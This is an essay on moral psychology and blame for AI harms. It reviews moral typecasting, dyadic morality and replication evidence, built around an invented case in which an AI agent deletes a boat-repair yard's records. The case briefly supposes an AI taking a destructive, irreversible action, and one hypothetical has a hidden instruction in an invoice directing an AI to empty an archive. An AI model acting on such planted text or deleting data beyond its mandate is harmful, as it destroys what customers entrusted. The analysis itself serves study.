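# Whether seeing an AI as a victim or as an actor shifts blame for the harm it causes

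## What are moral agents, moral patients and blame?

When an AI system contributes to harm, people seldom blame only one party. They may divide the blame among the company that built the system, the company that deployed it, the person who gave it the task, the injured person, and the system itself. Moral psychologists have proposed that these judgments depend on whether people see each party as something that acts or as something that others can wrong. They developed this idea mainly from judgments about humans. AI systems are hard to fit into it because most people think these systems can plan and act to some degree but feel almost nothing.

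In an invented case, a company stores business records for small clients and uses an AI agent to look after the archive. (An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks such as moving and deleting files without a person directing each step.) The storage company rents the model from an AI firm. An employee sees that the archive is nearly full and types "clear out the old stuff." The agent deletes every file that nobody has opened for two years, including the invoices and service histories of a boat-repair yard. The yard needs these records for tax and warranty claims and has no copy of its own. The AI firm supplies a setting that makes the agent ask before it deletes anything, but the storage company had switched it off because the questions slowed people down.

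Here the AI firm is the developer, the storage company is the deployer, the employee is the user and the yard is the injured customer. The AI is the agent that did the deleting.

### Agents and patients

A moral agent is someone or something that people see as able to do right or wrong, and so as open to praise and blame. A moral patient is someone or something that people think others can wrong or benefit. A healthy adult is both. A baby is a patient but hardly an agent, since people think hurting a baby wrongs it but don't blame it for breaking a vase.

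Psychologists use "moral agent" and "moral patient" to describe what people perceive, whether or not an AI can really do wrong or be wronged. Both are matters of degree, and Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) warn in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* against assuming that people sort machines into one category or the other.

These moral perceptions rest on perceptions of mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) examined whether people judge minds on a single scale, from less mind to more, or on more than one. Their online surveys covered thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, an adult man and woman, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, such as which of the two is more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen of the questions were about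 mental capacities, and six were about the respondent's own attitudes, such as which character he or she liked more. About 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, and found two. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, made up a dimension they named experience. Seven others, including self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought, made up agency. Perceived experience is how far people think an entity can feel, and perceived agency is how far they think it can plan, choose and control itself. Perceived agency is a judgment about an entity's mind and is different from moral agency. A chess program, for example, can plan without any question of right and wrong coming up.

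Two of the attitude questions related these dimensions to morality. In one, respondents imagined that both characters had caused a person's death and chose which deserved punishment more. Their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). In the other, they chose which character it would be more painful to harm, and their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues concluded that agency is linked to responsibility and experience to rights. They did not find that an entity loses one as it gains the other, which is the further claim of moral typecasting. The adult humans in their survey scored high on both agency and experience.

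Those correlations are less firm than they look. Each is based on the average scores of only thirteen characters, so an unusual one like God or the robot can change the result a lot, and the respondents were volunteers, most of whom came through links on psychology websites. Researchers also disagree about what the two dimensions describe. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call it premature to conclude that people divide mental life itself into experience and agency, since comparing a frog with God may show how people tell beings apart but not how they think about minds. Their own work found three groupings, which they labelled body, heart and mind. Researchers on AI have mostly kept the two-dimensional scheme anyway, and they report the results of nearly all the relevant experiments in its terms.

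### Where people place AI systems

In 2007, respondents rated the robot Kismet between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl on agency, but close to a dead woman on experience. The text they read may have raised Kismet's ratings, because Gray and colleagues had described the robot as "sociable" and used the pronoun "his".

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) made a much wider comparison in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, with preregistered hypotheses and methods. Their 975 participants matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant rated 13 entities from a pool of 26, which included 14 AI systems, after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. Two questions measured moral agency and two measured moral patiency, all on a scale from 0 to 100. For agency, participants rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much moral responsibility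 it would deserve for a bad outcome. For patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

| Quality | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy) | 94 |
| Experience | 5 (Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
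| Moral agency | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (Tesla Full Self-Driving car) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | 18 (Roomba) | 36 (Jennie) | 95 |

The system most like the storage company's agent was AgentGPT, a program that breaks a goal into subtasks and carries them out. People rated its agency about the same as a chicken's. They did not reliably distinguish AgentGPT or ChatGPT from a rock when rating experience.

People's ratings of an AI's moral agency were only weakly related to how much of a mind they thought it had. They gave the Tesla about as much moral agency as a chimpanzee, although they thought the car had far less of a mind. Cicero ranked first on agency but scored higher than only two other AI systems on moral agency. In the statistical model that Ladak and colleagues fitted, an AI with no agency and no experience would still score about 32 out of 100 for moral agency, and agency and experience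 together explained only 11% of the variation. The researchers suggest that the ratings may also reflect the damage a system can do, since cars kill people and a mental-health chatbot can hurt a vulnerable user. Or people may want somebody to hold responsible and choose whatever is closest to the harm. Some participants may also have been rating Tesla the company. The researchers concede that the two questions cannot fully rule this out, but their supplementary analysis made them think it unlikely to explain the results.

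Figures from 2026 show the same gap between acting and feeling. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave AI in general an average of 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. After fifteen minutes with a companion chatbot, they gave that chatbot 3.92 and 2.29. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors, all with at least a bachelor's degree, similar questions about the AI systems they use in daily life. Of these jurors, 66% rated the systems at zero for both pain and pleasure. The scales differ too much to show a trend, but these results don't suggest that more capable systems have convinced most people that software feels.

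In an apparently conflicting result, 67% of 300 US residents surveyed credited ChatGPT with some level of consciousness, according to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording probably explains much of this. Any amount above none counted, and "consciousness" is ambiguous. In the 2007 data it was tied almost equally to experience and to agency, so a person can consider a clever program conscious while denying that it feels pain. When a national survey defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, only 10% said ChatGPT had it, according to Ladak and colleagues. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) also describes people's perception of digital minds as malleable, shifting with the role an AI plays and the setting in which they meet it.

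### How people arrive at blame

Philosophers use "blame" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) lists beliefs, emotions, rebukes and sanctions as responses that blame may include. AI researchers often borrow a narrower psychological account from *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014), which treats blame as a judgment about an agent that the blamer must be able to give reasons for. Blame in this sense differs from anger, which can be about something other than an agent, such as the weather, and from judging an action wrong, which someone can do without holding anybody at fault.

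In their path model, an observer notices an event that breaks a norm and looks for an agent who caused it. If there is none, the observer may be upset but has no one to blame. If there is one, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally. For an intentional act, the observer weighs the agent's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse. For an unintentional one, the observer considers whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity), and blames the agent only if both are true. People can skip steps when they already know the answers.

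In the storage case, the norm is clearly that a company should not destroy records it keeps for other people. None of the people involved wanted the yard's files deleted, so the unintentional branch applies to all of them. The employee should have said which files to delete and could have done so in one more sentence. The storage company is the strongest candidate for blame because it had taken on the job of keeping the records safe and had switched off the setting that would have saved them. The AI firm could have made that setting compulsory, but whether it had a duty to is arguable, since business customers want to configure what they pay for. The yard could have kept a copy, but it was already paying the storage company to do that.

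With the AI, the difficulty comes much earlier on the path. Malle and colleagues hold that causing an event does not make something a morally eligible agent unless it can also understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour through intentional control. Those abilities overlap heavily with perceived agency. An observer who thinks the AI lacks them stops there and treats it as part of the means by which the storage company did the damage, like a faulty shredder. An observer who thinks the AI has them must go on to consider whether it acted intentionally. The AI deleted the files on purpose, in some sense, but it did not set out to destroy records that the yard needed. If the observer sees the deletion as deliberate, the AI had a respectable reason, since an employee had asked for space. If the observer sees it as an accident, the question is whether the AI should have checked first,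 when its own deployer had turned the checking off.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on four cases, one of them close to this: an AI system asked to fix a restaurant's slow website deletes a neighbour's business data from a shared server. Mock jurors answered yes-or-no questions about causation, intention, obligation and capacity, then divided legal fault in percentages, rather than rating how much blame each party deserved by itself. Where two parties had both caused the harm by accident and one stood further along the path, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares were assigned at random. But parties with identical answers got shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. So the model predicts fairly well which party gets more blame, but is poor at predicting how much. The test also somewhat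 favoured the model, because the jurors answered from one-line hints that more or less gave the answers away. And the jurors answered these questions only for the victim, the deployer and the user, so they were never asked whether the AI had an obligation.

The older evidence on obligation is also weak. Most experiments hold obligation constant, as Malle and colleagues acknowledge, whereas disputes about AI often depend on who was supposed to be checking. Spellman objects in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that the steps may not run in only one direction. On her account, blame and causal judgment can influence each other, so an observer who already thinks the storage company was careless may come to see it as more of a cause.

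### What it can mean to call an AI a victim

People may also see the AI that did the damage as a victim. The word "victim" covers three separate ideas.

People may believe that the AI can suffer. This belief is about what the AI is, not what has happened to it, and the experience ratings measure it. An experimenter can induce this belief by telling people that the storage company's agent feels pain, without changing any event in the story. Strictly speaking, that makes the agent a possible victim, meaning a moral patient whom nobody has yet wronged.

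Observers may instead learn that somebody mistreated the agent in the past, for example that the staff had spent months typing abuse at it before the day of the deletion. This history is comparable to the violent childhood that a defence lawyer brings up at sentencing, and the path model has no step for it. Past abuse might lower blame because observers think it warped the way the agent works and left it less able to do better. If they believe the agent can feel, it might also lower blame because they feel sorry for it.

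Finally, someone may have misused or manipulated the AI in the incident itself. Suppose an outsider had hidden a line of text in an uploaded invoice, instructing any AI that read it to empty the archive. The agent would then be a victim in roughly the same sense as a bank clerk who pays out on a forged cheque. Observers may well blame the agent less, but the path model can explain this without reference to suffering, because there is a new culprit who acted intentionally and for bad reasons, and the agent had less chance of avoiding the harm. An observer can accept this explanation and still rate the agent's capacity for pain at zero.

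An experiment that finds less blame for a manipulated AI therefore does not support the idea that people blame a thing less when they think it can suffer. To test that idea, a story has to change what people think the AI can feel while keeping the culprit, the instruction and the safeguards the same. A story in which hackers torment a whimpering robot until it deletes files changes all of these at once, so any of them could explain a fall in blame.

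## What does moral typecasting predict about who gets blamed?

The idea that people blame a thing less when they think it can suffer comes from research on how people judge other people. In 2009 the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that the more someone looks like a moral agent, the less they look like a moral patient, and vice versa. They called this moral typecasting. Gray and other colleagues later made it part of dyadic morality, the theory that people understand every wrong as an intentional agent harming a suffering patient. Typecasting is easier to follow as a consequence of this larger theory.

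### A wrong needs an agent and a patient

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) begins with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers can't know what the man did, because "gish" is not a word, but they immediately judge it immoral. The sentence describes someone who acts intentionally, someone vulnerable, and damage that the first person causes to the second. Schein and Gray define harm as this combination. A landslide that injures people isn't harm in their sense, because no agent intended it.

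Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, describe the pair as a template, like the image that comes to mind when people hear the word "dog". Most people think of an animal with fur, a tail and a bark, but they still recognise a dog that lacks one of these. Similarly, people can condemn an act that has no obvious victim, but the theory holds that they will tend to see a victim in it.

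This account treats harm as a matter of degree. It predicts that people will condemn an act more strongly when the doer has more agency, when the victim has more capacity to feel, and when the causal link between them is clearer. Schein and Gray contrast a chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face with a one-year-old who squashes an ant. For the causal link, they cite a study in which people condemned a company less for raising a drug's price through an intermediary than for raising it directly. Similarly, an AI firm whose model reaches customers through a storage company may get less blame for that reason alone.

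Because of the template, people also tend to supply a culprit when they see suffering without one, which the 2012 article calls dyadic completion. In its most vivid example, a medieval court tried and hanged a pig that had been found next to a dead child. The article also reports that US states with worse health have more firm believers in God, and offers the explanation that people attribute their suffering to a divine agent. That correlation is weak support, since states differ in income, age and much else. But the general idea would help explain why people can still blame an AI that hardly seems to have a mind, such as the one that deleted the boat-repair yard's records.

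Schein and Gray concede that the 2012 claims "outpaced the evidence". Their revised theory adds a broken norm and negative feeling as ingredients of moral judgment, but it still uses perceived harm to separate the immoral from the merely unconventional.

The archive incident is still awkward for them because nobody in it meant to destroy the yard's files. Critics had already objected that dyadic morality cannot explain why people condemn negligence. Schein and Gray reply that people condemn a careless act because they imagine the harm it could do, as with a drunk driver who gets home safely. This may explain why an observer disapproves of the storage company for switching off the confirmation setting, but it helps much less in dividing blame between a careless company and a careless employee. The questions about obligation and capacity in Malle and colleagues' path model are more useful for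 that.

### From two roles to typecasting

Gray and colleagues begin their argument for typecasting by observing that a wrong normally requires two people. They ask the reader to imagine a theft in which the thief and the victim are the same person. This would not be theft, because the person is only taking money out of their own wallet.

It follows that no one can fill both roles in a single act. Gray and Wegner compare this with dominance, where if one person dominates another, the second does not dominate the first. According to the 2012 article, people find a second party even in suicide, where one person seems to fill both roles. That party is either the family left behind or whoever drove the person to it.

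Finally, someone people have seen as a victim in one situation will still look like a victim in the next, and so will seem less able to do wrong. The article illustrates this with Leonard Nimoy, who played the coldly rational Spock in *Star Trek*. Audiences assumed that Nimoy was rational too, and they kept seeing Spock in his other roles.

Only the first two steps have any logic behind them. A man who was robbed on Monday can rob somebody on Tuesday, and being robbed doesn't logically make him any less guilty. The claim that people still treat him as less guilty is psychological and needs to be tested with experiments.

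If the claim is right, typecasting should affect how people perceive minds as well as whom they blame. People should think that heroes and villains feel less pain than others do, and that victims are less capable of planning and intending. The 2012 article applies this to crimes of passion. It says people excuse a killer as the victim of his own emotions because rage and fear are hard to reconcile with planning. The path model can explain the same leniency without typecasting, since a man in a rage has less control over what he does.

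Typecasting can also change how people see bystanders, an effect Gray and Wegner call moral contrast. If people see a patient, they expect an agent too, and may cast a bystander in that role. If they see an agent, they may start to see the bystander as a patient.

### How a trade-off can fit with two separate dimensions

Typecasting implies that more agency means less experience, and vice versa. This seems to contradict the 2007 survey, in which adult humans scored high on both.

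Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, answer with a point about geometry. Suppose each entity is a dot on a graph, with agency (a) along one axis and experience (e) along the other, both measured from their averages and in comparable units. Turning the axes by 45 degrees leaves every dot where it was but gives each one two new coordinates:

m = (a + e) / √2

d = (a − e) / √2

The quantity m measures how much mind people see in an entity overall, and d measures whether that mind leans towards agency (acting) or experience (feeling). An adult human has a high m and a d near zero. A baby's d is negative, because people credit it with feeling and little agency, and God's is positive. Typecasting is then the claim that casting someone in a moral role shifts their d. As long as m stays the same, any gain in perceived agency comes with an equal loss of perceived experience.

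This shows that the two findings are compatible, but it isn't evidence for typecasting. If agency and experience are uncorrelated and equally spread out, then m and d are uncorrelated too, so the survey fits the new axes as well as the old ones. The survey also compared different entities, while typecasting concerns one entity in different roles. Similarly, spending on food and spending on travel might be unrelated across many households, even though a single household on a fixed budget has to cut one to raise the other.

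Whether the budget is fixed matters a great deal for AI. People in typecasting experiments judge adult men, whose minds nobody doubts, but people credit AI systems with little experience, as Ladak and colleagues note. Someone who learns that the storage company's agent can feel pain might shift it along d, towards the patient's end, and blame it less. But they might equally decide that the agent has much more of a mind than they had thought, raise m, and credit it with more intention and self-control as well, in which case they could blame it more. Typecasting predicts the first outcome, but neither the rotation nor the 2007 survey gives any reason to rule out the second.

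### The experiments on blame

Gray and Wegner recruited passers-by in dining halls, shopping centres and train stations on and around a city campus. In most of the studies relevant to blame, participants compared two men, Michael and Jeffrey, on a scale from 1 ("definitely Michael") to 7 ("definitely Jeffrey"), with 4 for "can't decide".

The cleanest test is Study 3a, in which 78 participants read that Michael was genetically sensitive to pain and that Jeffrey was genetically less sensitive. As a check, the researchers asked which man got more pleasure from a massage. Participants leaned towards Michael (3.19), so they saw him as more sensitive in general. They then read that the two men had stolen a car together and rated which one should be held more responsible. The average was 4.41, a small but statistically reliable lean towards Jeffrey.

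The result is interesting because sensitivity to pain has no obvious bearing on guilt for stealing a car. No one in the story had hurt Michael, so participants had little reason to feel sorry for him. But they may have pictured a man who hardly feels pain as tougher and so more likely to have led the theft. Participants also judged only who was more responsible, so the result can't show whether they blamed Michael less or Jeffrey more.

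Study 4a addressed the worry about toughness, although it tested the effect in the other direction, from agency to pain. Its 103 participants read that Jeffrey had talked Michael either into leaving a restaurant without paying or into booking particular flights for a business trip. Both groups thought Jeffrey had acted more intentionally than Michael, and to about the same degree (5.51 and 5.30). In both stories, each man then tripped and scraped his hands. Participants who had read about the restaurant thought Michael felt more pain than Jeffrey (3.47), while those who had read about the flights saw no difference (4.09). Gray and Wegner conclude that agency reduces perceived sensitivity to pain only when it is moral agency.

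This distinction is easy to miss with AI. People see more agency in a program when they are told that it plans well and works without supervision, just as they see more agency in a man when they are told that he is good at booking flights. But Gray and Wegner's evidence suggests that typecasting should begin only once people think of the program as doing right or wrong.

Gray and Wegner's Study 5 tested whether people keep seeing someone in the same role in a later situation. In the story, Michael and Jeffrey want the same promotion, and Jeffrey hides a vial of cocaine in Michael's desk, which gets Michael fired. Later, each man short-changes a waitress. The 101 participants thought Michael deserved less blame than Jeffrey for short-changing her, with an average of 3.76.

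On the scale as the paper describes it, however, 3.76 would mean slightly more blame for Michael. The pain result from the same study (4.27) is also the wrong way round, so the researchers probably swapped the ends of the scale without saying so. Either way, the average blame rating was only about a quarter of a point from "can't decide". The design also doesn't show whether the difference came from people's views of Jeffrey or of Michael. Jeffrey had just framed a colleague, and people may have judged him harshly because he seemed a bad man, whatever they thought of Michael.

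Gray and Wegner's 2011 paper, *To Escape Blame, Don't Be a Hero—Be a Victim*, found that victims receive less blame than both do-gooders and the average person, as Gray and colleagues report. The average person has not framed anyone, so the victim's advantage cannot come only from the contrast with a villain.

The comparison with do-gooders is the more surprising one. On the typecasting view, a hero is still an agent, and so can be blamed as well as praised. If good deeds instead offset later wrongs, people might well go easiest on a wrongdoer with a heroic past.

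An alternative explanation is that people blame victims less because they pity them. Study 3a is weak evidence against this, because Michael's genes gave people no misfortune to pity. If pity is the reason, an AI would have to arouse pity to escape any blame, and just telling people that it can feel might not be enough.

People also blame victims quite often, most notoriously after sexual assault, which seems to contradict typecasting. Gray and colleagues, who defend the theory, argue that many of the classic studies of victim-blaming made participants uncomfortable or complicit in the suffering, and that uninvolved observers behave as typecasting predicts. Schein and Gray add that an observer who blames a victim has swapped the roles and sees the attacker as the one who was wronged. But if less blame for a victim supports the theory and more blame shows that observers swapped the roles,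 no pattern of blame can count against the theory. A fair test has to measure separately whom people see as the patient, before asking them about blame.

Study 6 is the only one of these experiments about a bystander. Its 76 participants read about David, a high-school science teacher who shares a train cabin with someone called Alex. Half read that Alex was a decorated Red Cross pilot, and the rest read that he was an eleven-year-old boy on his way to an orphanage. Terrorists board the train and decide to torture everyone, but the passengers revolt and overpower them. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated David's responsibility for the revolt at 2.46 when he sat with the orphan and 2.07 when he sat with the pilot. They also thought David could withstand more torture when he sat with the orphan.

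Gray and Wegner interpret this as moral contrast, since David himself was the same in both versions. But the revolt was a good thing, so the study measured credit rather than blame. A simpler explanation is that somebody must have led the revolt, and a teacher is a more likely leader than a frightened child, but not more likely than a former army medic. Participants could have reached both ratings by working out who probably did what, without perceiving David's mind any differently. His apparent resistance to torture is harder to explain this way, and it was the larger of the two effects.

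The researchers acknowledged that they preferred direct comparisons ("who deserves more blame?") partly because some of the effects had been harder to detect in pretests without them. They also worried that participants could guess what the experimenter wanted. A juror dividing fault between several parties does make such comparisons, but someone reading a news story about one company and its chatbot may not. Xiao, in *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, describes an attempt to repeat the work under a plan fixed in advance. Gray has kept to the claim that people typecast others as victims or victimisers, repeating it with Kubin in *Victimhood*, a review of research on how people perceive victims.

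### Four predictions for AI

The participants in these experiments judged car thieves, a dishonest colleague and a teacher on a train, but never an AI. If the same psychology applies to machines, it yields two predictions about the AI and two about the people around it.

The first prediction is that people will blame an AI more when they see it as a moral agent. Much of this is true by definition, because a moral agent is something open to blame, and Gray and Wegner used blame and responsibility as measures of moral agency. In the 2007 survey, judgments of who deserved punishment correlated closely with perceived agency, which supports the prediction in this modest form. The path model predicts it too, because in that model an AI must be capable of intentional control before anyone can blame it.

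Moral typecasting also predicts that a heroic record won't protect an AI agent from blame, because people still see a hero as someone who acts. Suppose the storage company's agent had been in the news a month earlier for detecting a fraud that would have ruined several clients. On the typecasting view, people would still blame it for deleting the yard's files. Many companies would expect the good record to protect the agent, and would mention it in the agent's defence.

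The second prediction is that people will blame an AI less when they see it as a moral patient. Three of the human studies are relevant to this, and they match different versions of the archive story. Study 3a matches the version in which observers learn that the agent can feel pain and nothing else changes. Study 5 and the 2011 paper match the version in which observers learn that staff had spent months typing abuse at it. None of the three matches the version in which an outsider hides an instruction in an invoice.

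In the version with months of abuse, the deliberate harm may itself lead people to see more mind in the machine. Observers would then be judging an agent that seems both more wronged and more capable. The version with pain alone avoids this but runs into the problem of the fixed budget. Everybody already credited Michael with a mind, and his sensitivity to pain was a small adjustment to it. For most people, a program that feels pain would be a new kind of thing, and they may revise their view of what else it can do.

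The third prediction, from moral contrast, is that people will blame the humans connected to an AI more when they see the AI as a patient. Gray and Wegner speculate that anyone linked with a wronged person may look like a potential victimiser. In the archive incident, an observer who believes that the agent can suffer should think worse of the employee who typed "clear out the old stuff" and of the company that switched off the confirmation setting, although their actions are the same either way. The only experimental support is that David received extra credit when he sat beside the orphan.

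Researchers could easily find this effect by mistake. If the story says that the company's staff abused the agent, observers may simply blame the company for the abuse. Asking observers to divide a fixed total of blame can also produce the effect by arithmetic. Suppose an observer divides 100 points, giving 50 to the storage company, 20 to the AI, 15 to the employee, 10 to the AI firm and 5 to the yard. If the observer then decides that the AI deserves only 10, the other four must receive 10 more points between them, even if the observer thinks no worse of any of them. To find out whether people judge the humans more harshly, researchers have to ask them to rate how much blame each party deserves on a separate scale.

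The last prediction is that people should blame the humans beside an AI less when they see the AI as a moral agent. This prediction has the most obvious use for a company in trouble. If the storage company announces that its agent "decided" to delete the files and "should have known better", then the company, its employee and the AI firm should all look a little more like parties that something happened to. So should the yard, which would then get less blame for having kept no copy. The evidence is again Study 6, where David got a smaller share of the credit beside the pilot. As before, people may simply have been working out who probably led the revolt, which would explain the result just as well.

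The path model predicts the opposite for at least one of these parties. The more an agent can decide by itself, the stronger the case for keeping a setting that makes it ask first, so a company that describes its agent as highly independent is also giving a reason it should have supervised the agent. Observers who think about obligation may therefore blame the storage company more because of the same announcement.

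Dyadic morality is also hard to apply to the archive incident because it provides two roles and the incident has five parties. The yard is clearly a patient. If the AI is the agent, the theory doesn't settle whether the employee, the storage company, the AI firm or all three count as bystanders whose blame should fall. The drug-price study suggests that the AI firm would benefit most because it is furthest from the damage, but this effect of distance would occur even if nobody saw the AI as an agent.

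## Have the typecasting experiments held up?

Researchers have repeated only one of Gray and Wegner's experiments on a large scale, and the effect was slightly stronger than in the original. That experiment is of little use for deciding whether victims escape blame.

### The replication that worked

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Reviewers had approved the methods before anyone collected data. From the typecasting paper, the team chose Study 1a, in which someone pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts somebody else. In one version a man pushes the tray and a baby is the victim. In the other the baby pushes it and the man is the victim. (In Gray and Wegner's own account, the child is five.)

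The 8,002 participants in this experiment gave the man an average responsibility rating of 5.41 and the baby 3.77, on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. Here d was 0.95, compared with 0.80 among the original 69 participants. The difference was statistically significant in 95% of the separate samples. The effect held up much better than was typical in the project, where the median effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the repeats.

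But almost any theory of blame predicts that people will hold a man more responsible than a baby. In Malle and colleagues' path model, the baby gets little blame because it can't foresee that the glasses will break and has no duty to be careful. This explanation doesn't require the idea that people see the baby as a patient *and therefore* as less of an agent. The man may also have seemed more responsible partly because he injured a baby, while the baby injured a man.

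Klein and colleagues also confirmed that people think the man acted more intentionally than the baby (d = 0.50) and feels less pain when he is the one cut (d = 0.62). These results are consistent with the trade-off that typecasting predicts, but typecasting is a claim about what happens when the same person moves from one role to the other, and this experiment compares two different people. Babies differ from adults in many ways, and people could believe that babies are helpless and that they are sensitive to pain without deriving either belief from the other. Gray and Wegner themselves called it common sense that people see children as more vulnerable to pain.

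### The experiments that nobody seems to have repeated

The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists only one replication of Gray and Wegner's 2009 paper, Many Labs 2. That project didn't repeat the experiments with the pain-sensitive car thief, the framed colleague or the teacher on the train. The 2011 paper, which found that victims receive less blame than heroes or ordinary people, doesn't appear to have a published replication.

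One serious attempt to repeat the 2009 experiments got as far as a plan. In 2020 Xiao, a master's student working with the psychologist Gilad Feldman in Hong Kong, prepared to repeat several of them as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviews the methods and provisionally accepts the paper before data collection begins. The plan covered three studies and an extension to new cases. Xiao argued that the original studies had too few participants and measured each judgment with a single question. Xiao also objected that Gray and Wegner had claimed typecasting works the same way for good and bad deeds without testing all the combinations. Xiao wanted to add the missing conditions and to find out whether people typecast groups as well as individuals.

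Xiao's *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect* was written before formal data collection began, so its abstract has blanks for the number of participants and the findings. No results seem to have come out since.

Other researchers have extended the theory without repeating its experiments. *Moral Typecasting Explains Evaluations of Undocumented Immigrants* reports that people who described undocumented immigrants as agents of harm were more likely to support punitive policies. This fits typecasting, but it is a correlation between two opinions, and people who already want harsh policies have a motive to describe immigrants as dangerous.

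### How large were the original effects?

Gray and Wegner published enough figures to check the complaint about sample size. In Study 3a, about the two car thieves, the average was 4.41 on a scale whose midpoint, 4, meant "can't decide". The standard deviation was 0.95, so the effect size was (4.41 − 4) / 0.95, or about 0.43. In Study 5, where one man had framed the other, it was (4 − 3.76) / 0.84, or about 0.29. Both effect sizes measure distance from the midpoint, while the 0.80 for the man and the baby measures a gap between two groups, so they aren't directly comparable.

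In the 2011 paper, blame differed by about 0.5 between a victim and an ordinary person, but punishment taken alone did not differ significantly. This matters when applying the theory in court, because people may think a little better of a wrongdoer who has suffered and still want the same penalty.

Whether a study is big enough depends on the size of the effect it is looking for. Psychologists usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With two groups of n people each and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly

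d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

With 30 people per group, this comes to about 0.72. A study of that size can reliably detect a difference as obvious as the one between a man and a baby, but it would miss a true difference of 0.5 about half the time.

Study 6, which used the teacher on the train, is a good example of the problem. It had 76 participants, about 38 per group, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.64. The difference in how much credit David got for the revolt works out at only about 0.48. Even if that figure is exactly right, a repeat of the same size would find the effect only slightly more than half the time. The effect on how much torture people thought he could withstand was twice as large, but the predictions about blame depend on the effect on credit.

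The complaint about sample size is weaker for Studies 3a and 5, in which each participant compared the two men directly. For this design the formula becomes 2.8/√n. With 78 and 101 participants, the studies could reliably detect effects of about 0.32 and 0.28, and both reported larger effects, 0.43 and 0.29. If people had no preference between the two car thieves, a preference as large as the one in Study 3a would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

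These calculations assume the published effects are accurate, but published effects tend to shrink in replications. If the true effect in Study 3a is half the reported size, a new study would need about 170 people to detect it reliably. That is small by current standards, but nobody has published such a study.

Xiao's objection to single questions is harder to dismiss. In Study 3a, a second question about who planned the theft would have helped separate blame from guesses about who led it.

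### Do wrongdoers look more capable, or less?

Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) tested a different part of the theory in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*. They reasoned that if doing harm makes someone look like a moral agent, people should see a wrongdoer as having more self-control, planning and thought than an ordinary person. Research on dehumanisation, which here means denying someone mental capacities because of a wrong they have done, predicts the opposite.

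In the first of their six experiments, 60 Americans read about a 23-year-old called John, who either spent his nights mugging people, spent his nights giving food and shelter to others, or worked in retail. Participants then rated him from 1 to 7 on the seven capacities that made up agency in the 2007 survey. The mugger averaged 3.35, the retail worker 5.06 and the charitable John 5.95. Typecasting predicts the charitable John's high score, but it also predicts a high score for the mugger, who was rated well below the retail worker.

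The pattern held up in the other five experiments, though some of the differences were much smaller. One of these experiments was about a fictional cigarette company, which, like an AI system, isn't a person. The 98 participants rated the company's agency at 4.79 when its cigarettes caused less lung cancer than usual and at 4.03 when they caused more. The company did the same kind of thing in both versions, so participants couldn't have been reacting to how active it was.

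People might deny a wrongdoer's mental capacities to make punishing him feel more acceptable, or they might just conclude from what he did that he can't think clearly. The last experiment tested these explanations by varying John's reason for a mugging and the identity of his victim. Its 114 participants rated his agency higher when he needed money for food (3.79) than when he did it for fun (3.26). When the victim was the participant's own mother rather than a gang member, participants were much keener to punish John, but they rated his agency about the same. This favours the simpler explanation, that people infer a poor mind from senseless behaviour.

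The questions themselves may produce some of this result. The seven capacities include self-control and morality, so a mugger's low score is unsurprising. Khamitov and colleagues partly dealt with this by also using words such as "tenacious" and "energetic". A man who tortured stray animals scored lower on these than a man who delivered meals to the needy. He also scored lower than a man who played the guitar, but that gap wasn't quite statistically significant after they adjusted for how much participants liked each man.

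The findings count against the claim that observers attribute more agency to villains, but much less against the claim that victims escape blame, which these experiments didn't test. Khamitov and colleagues point out that people can blame someone without having a high opinion of his mind. They can blame a man for an impulsive assault because he made no effort to control himself. So an observer could blame the mugger severely and still think him less capable than the retail worker.

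For AI, this means that how much people blame a system after it causes harm may not match how much agency they see in it. People might blame the storage company's agent for deleting the boat-repair yard's records and also conclude that it is stupider than they had thought. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) tests the same two theories against each other using robots.

### Is there really a trade-off between acting and feeling?

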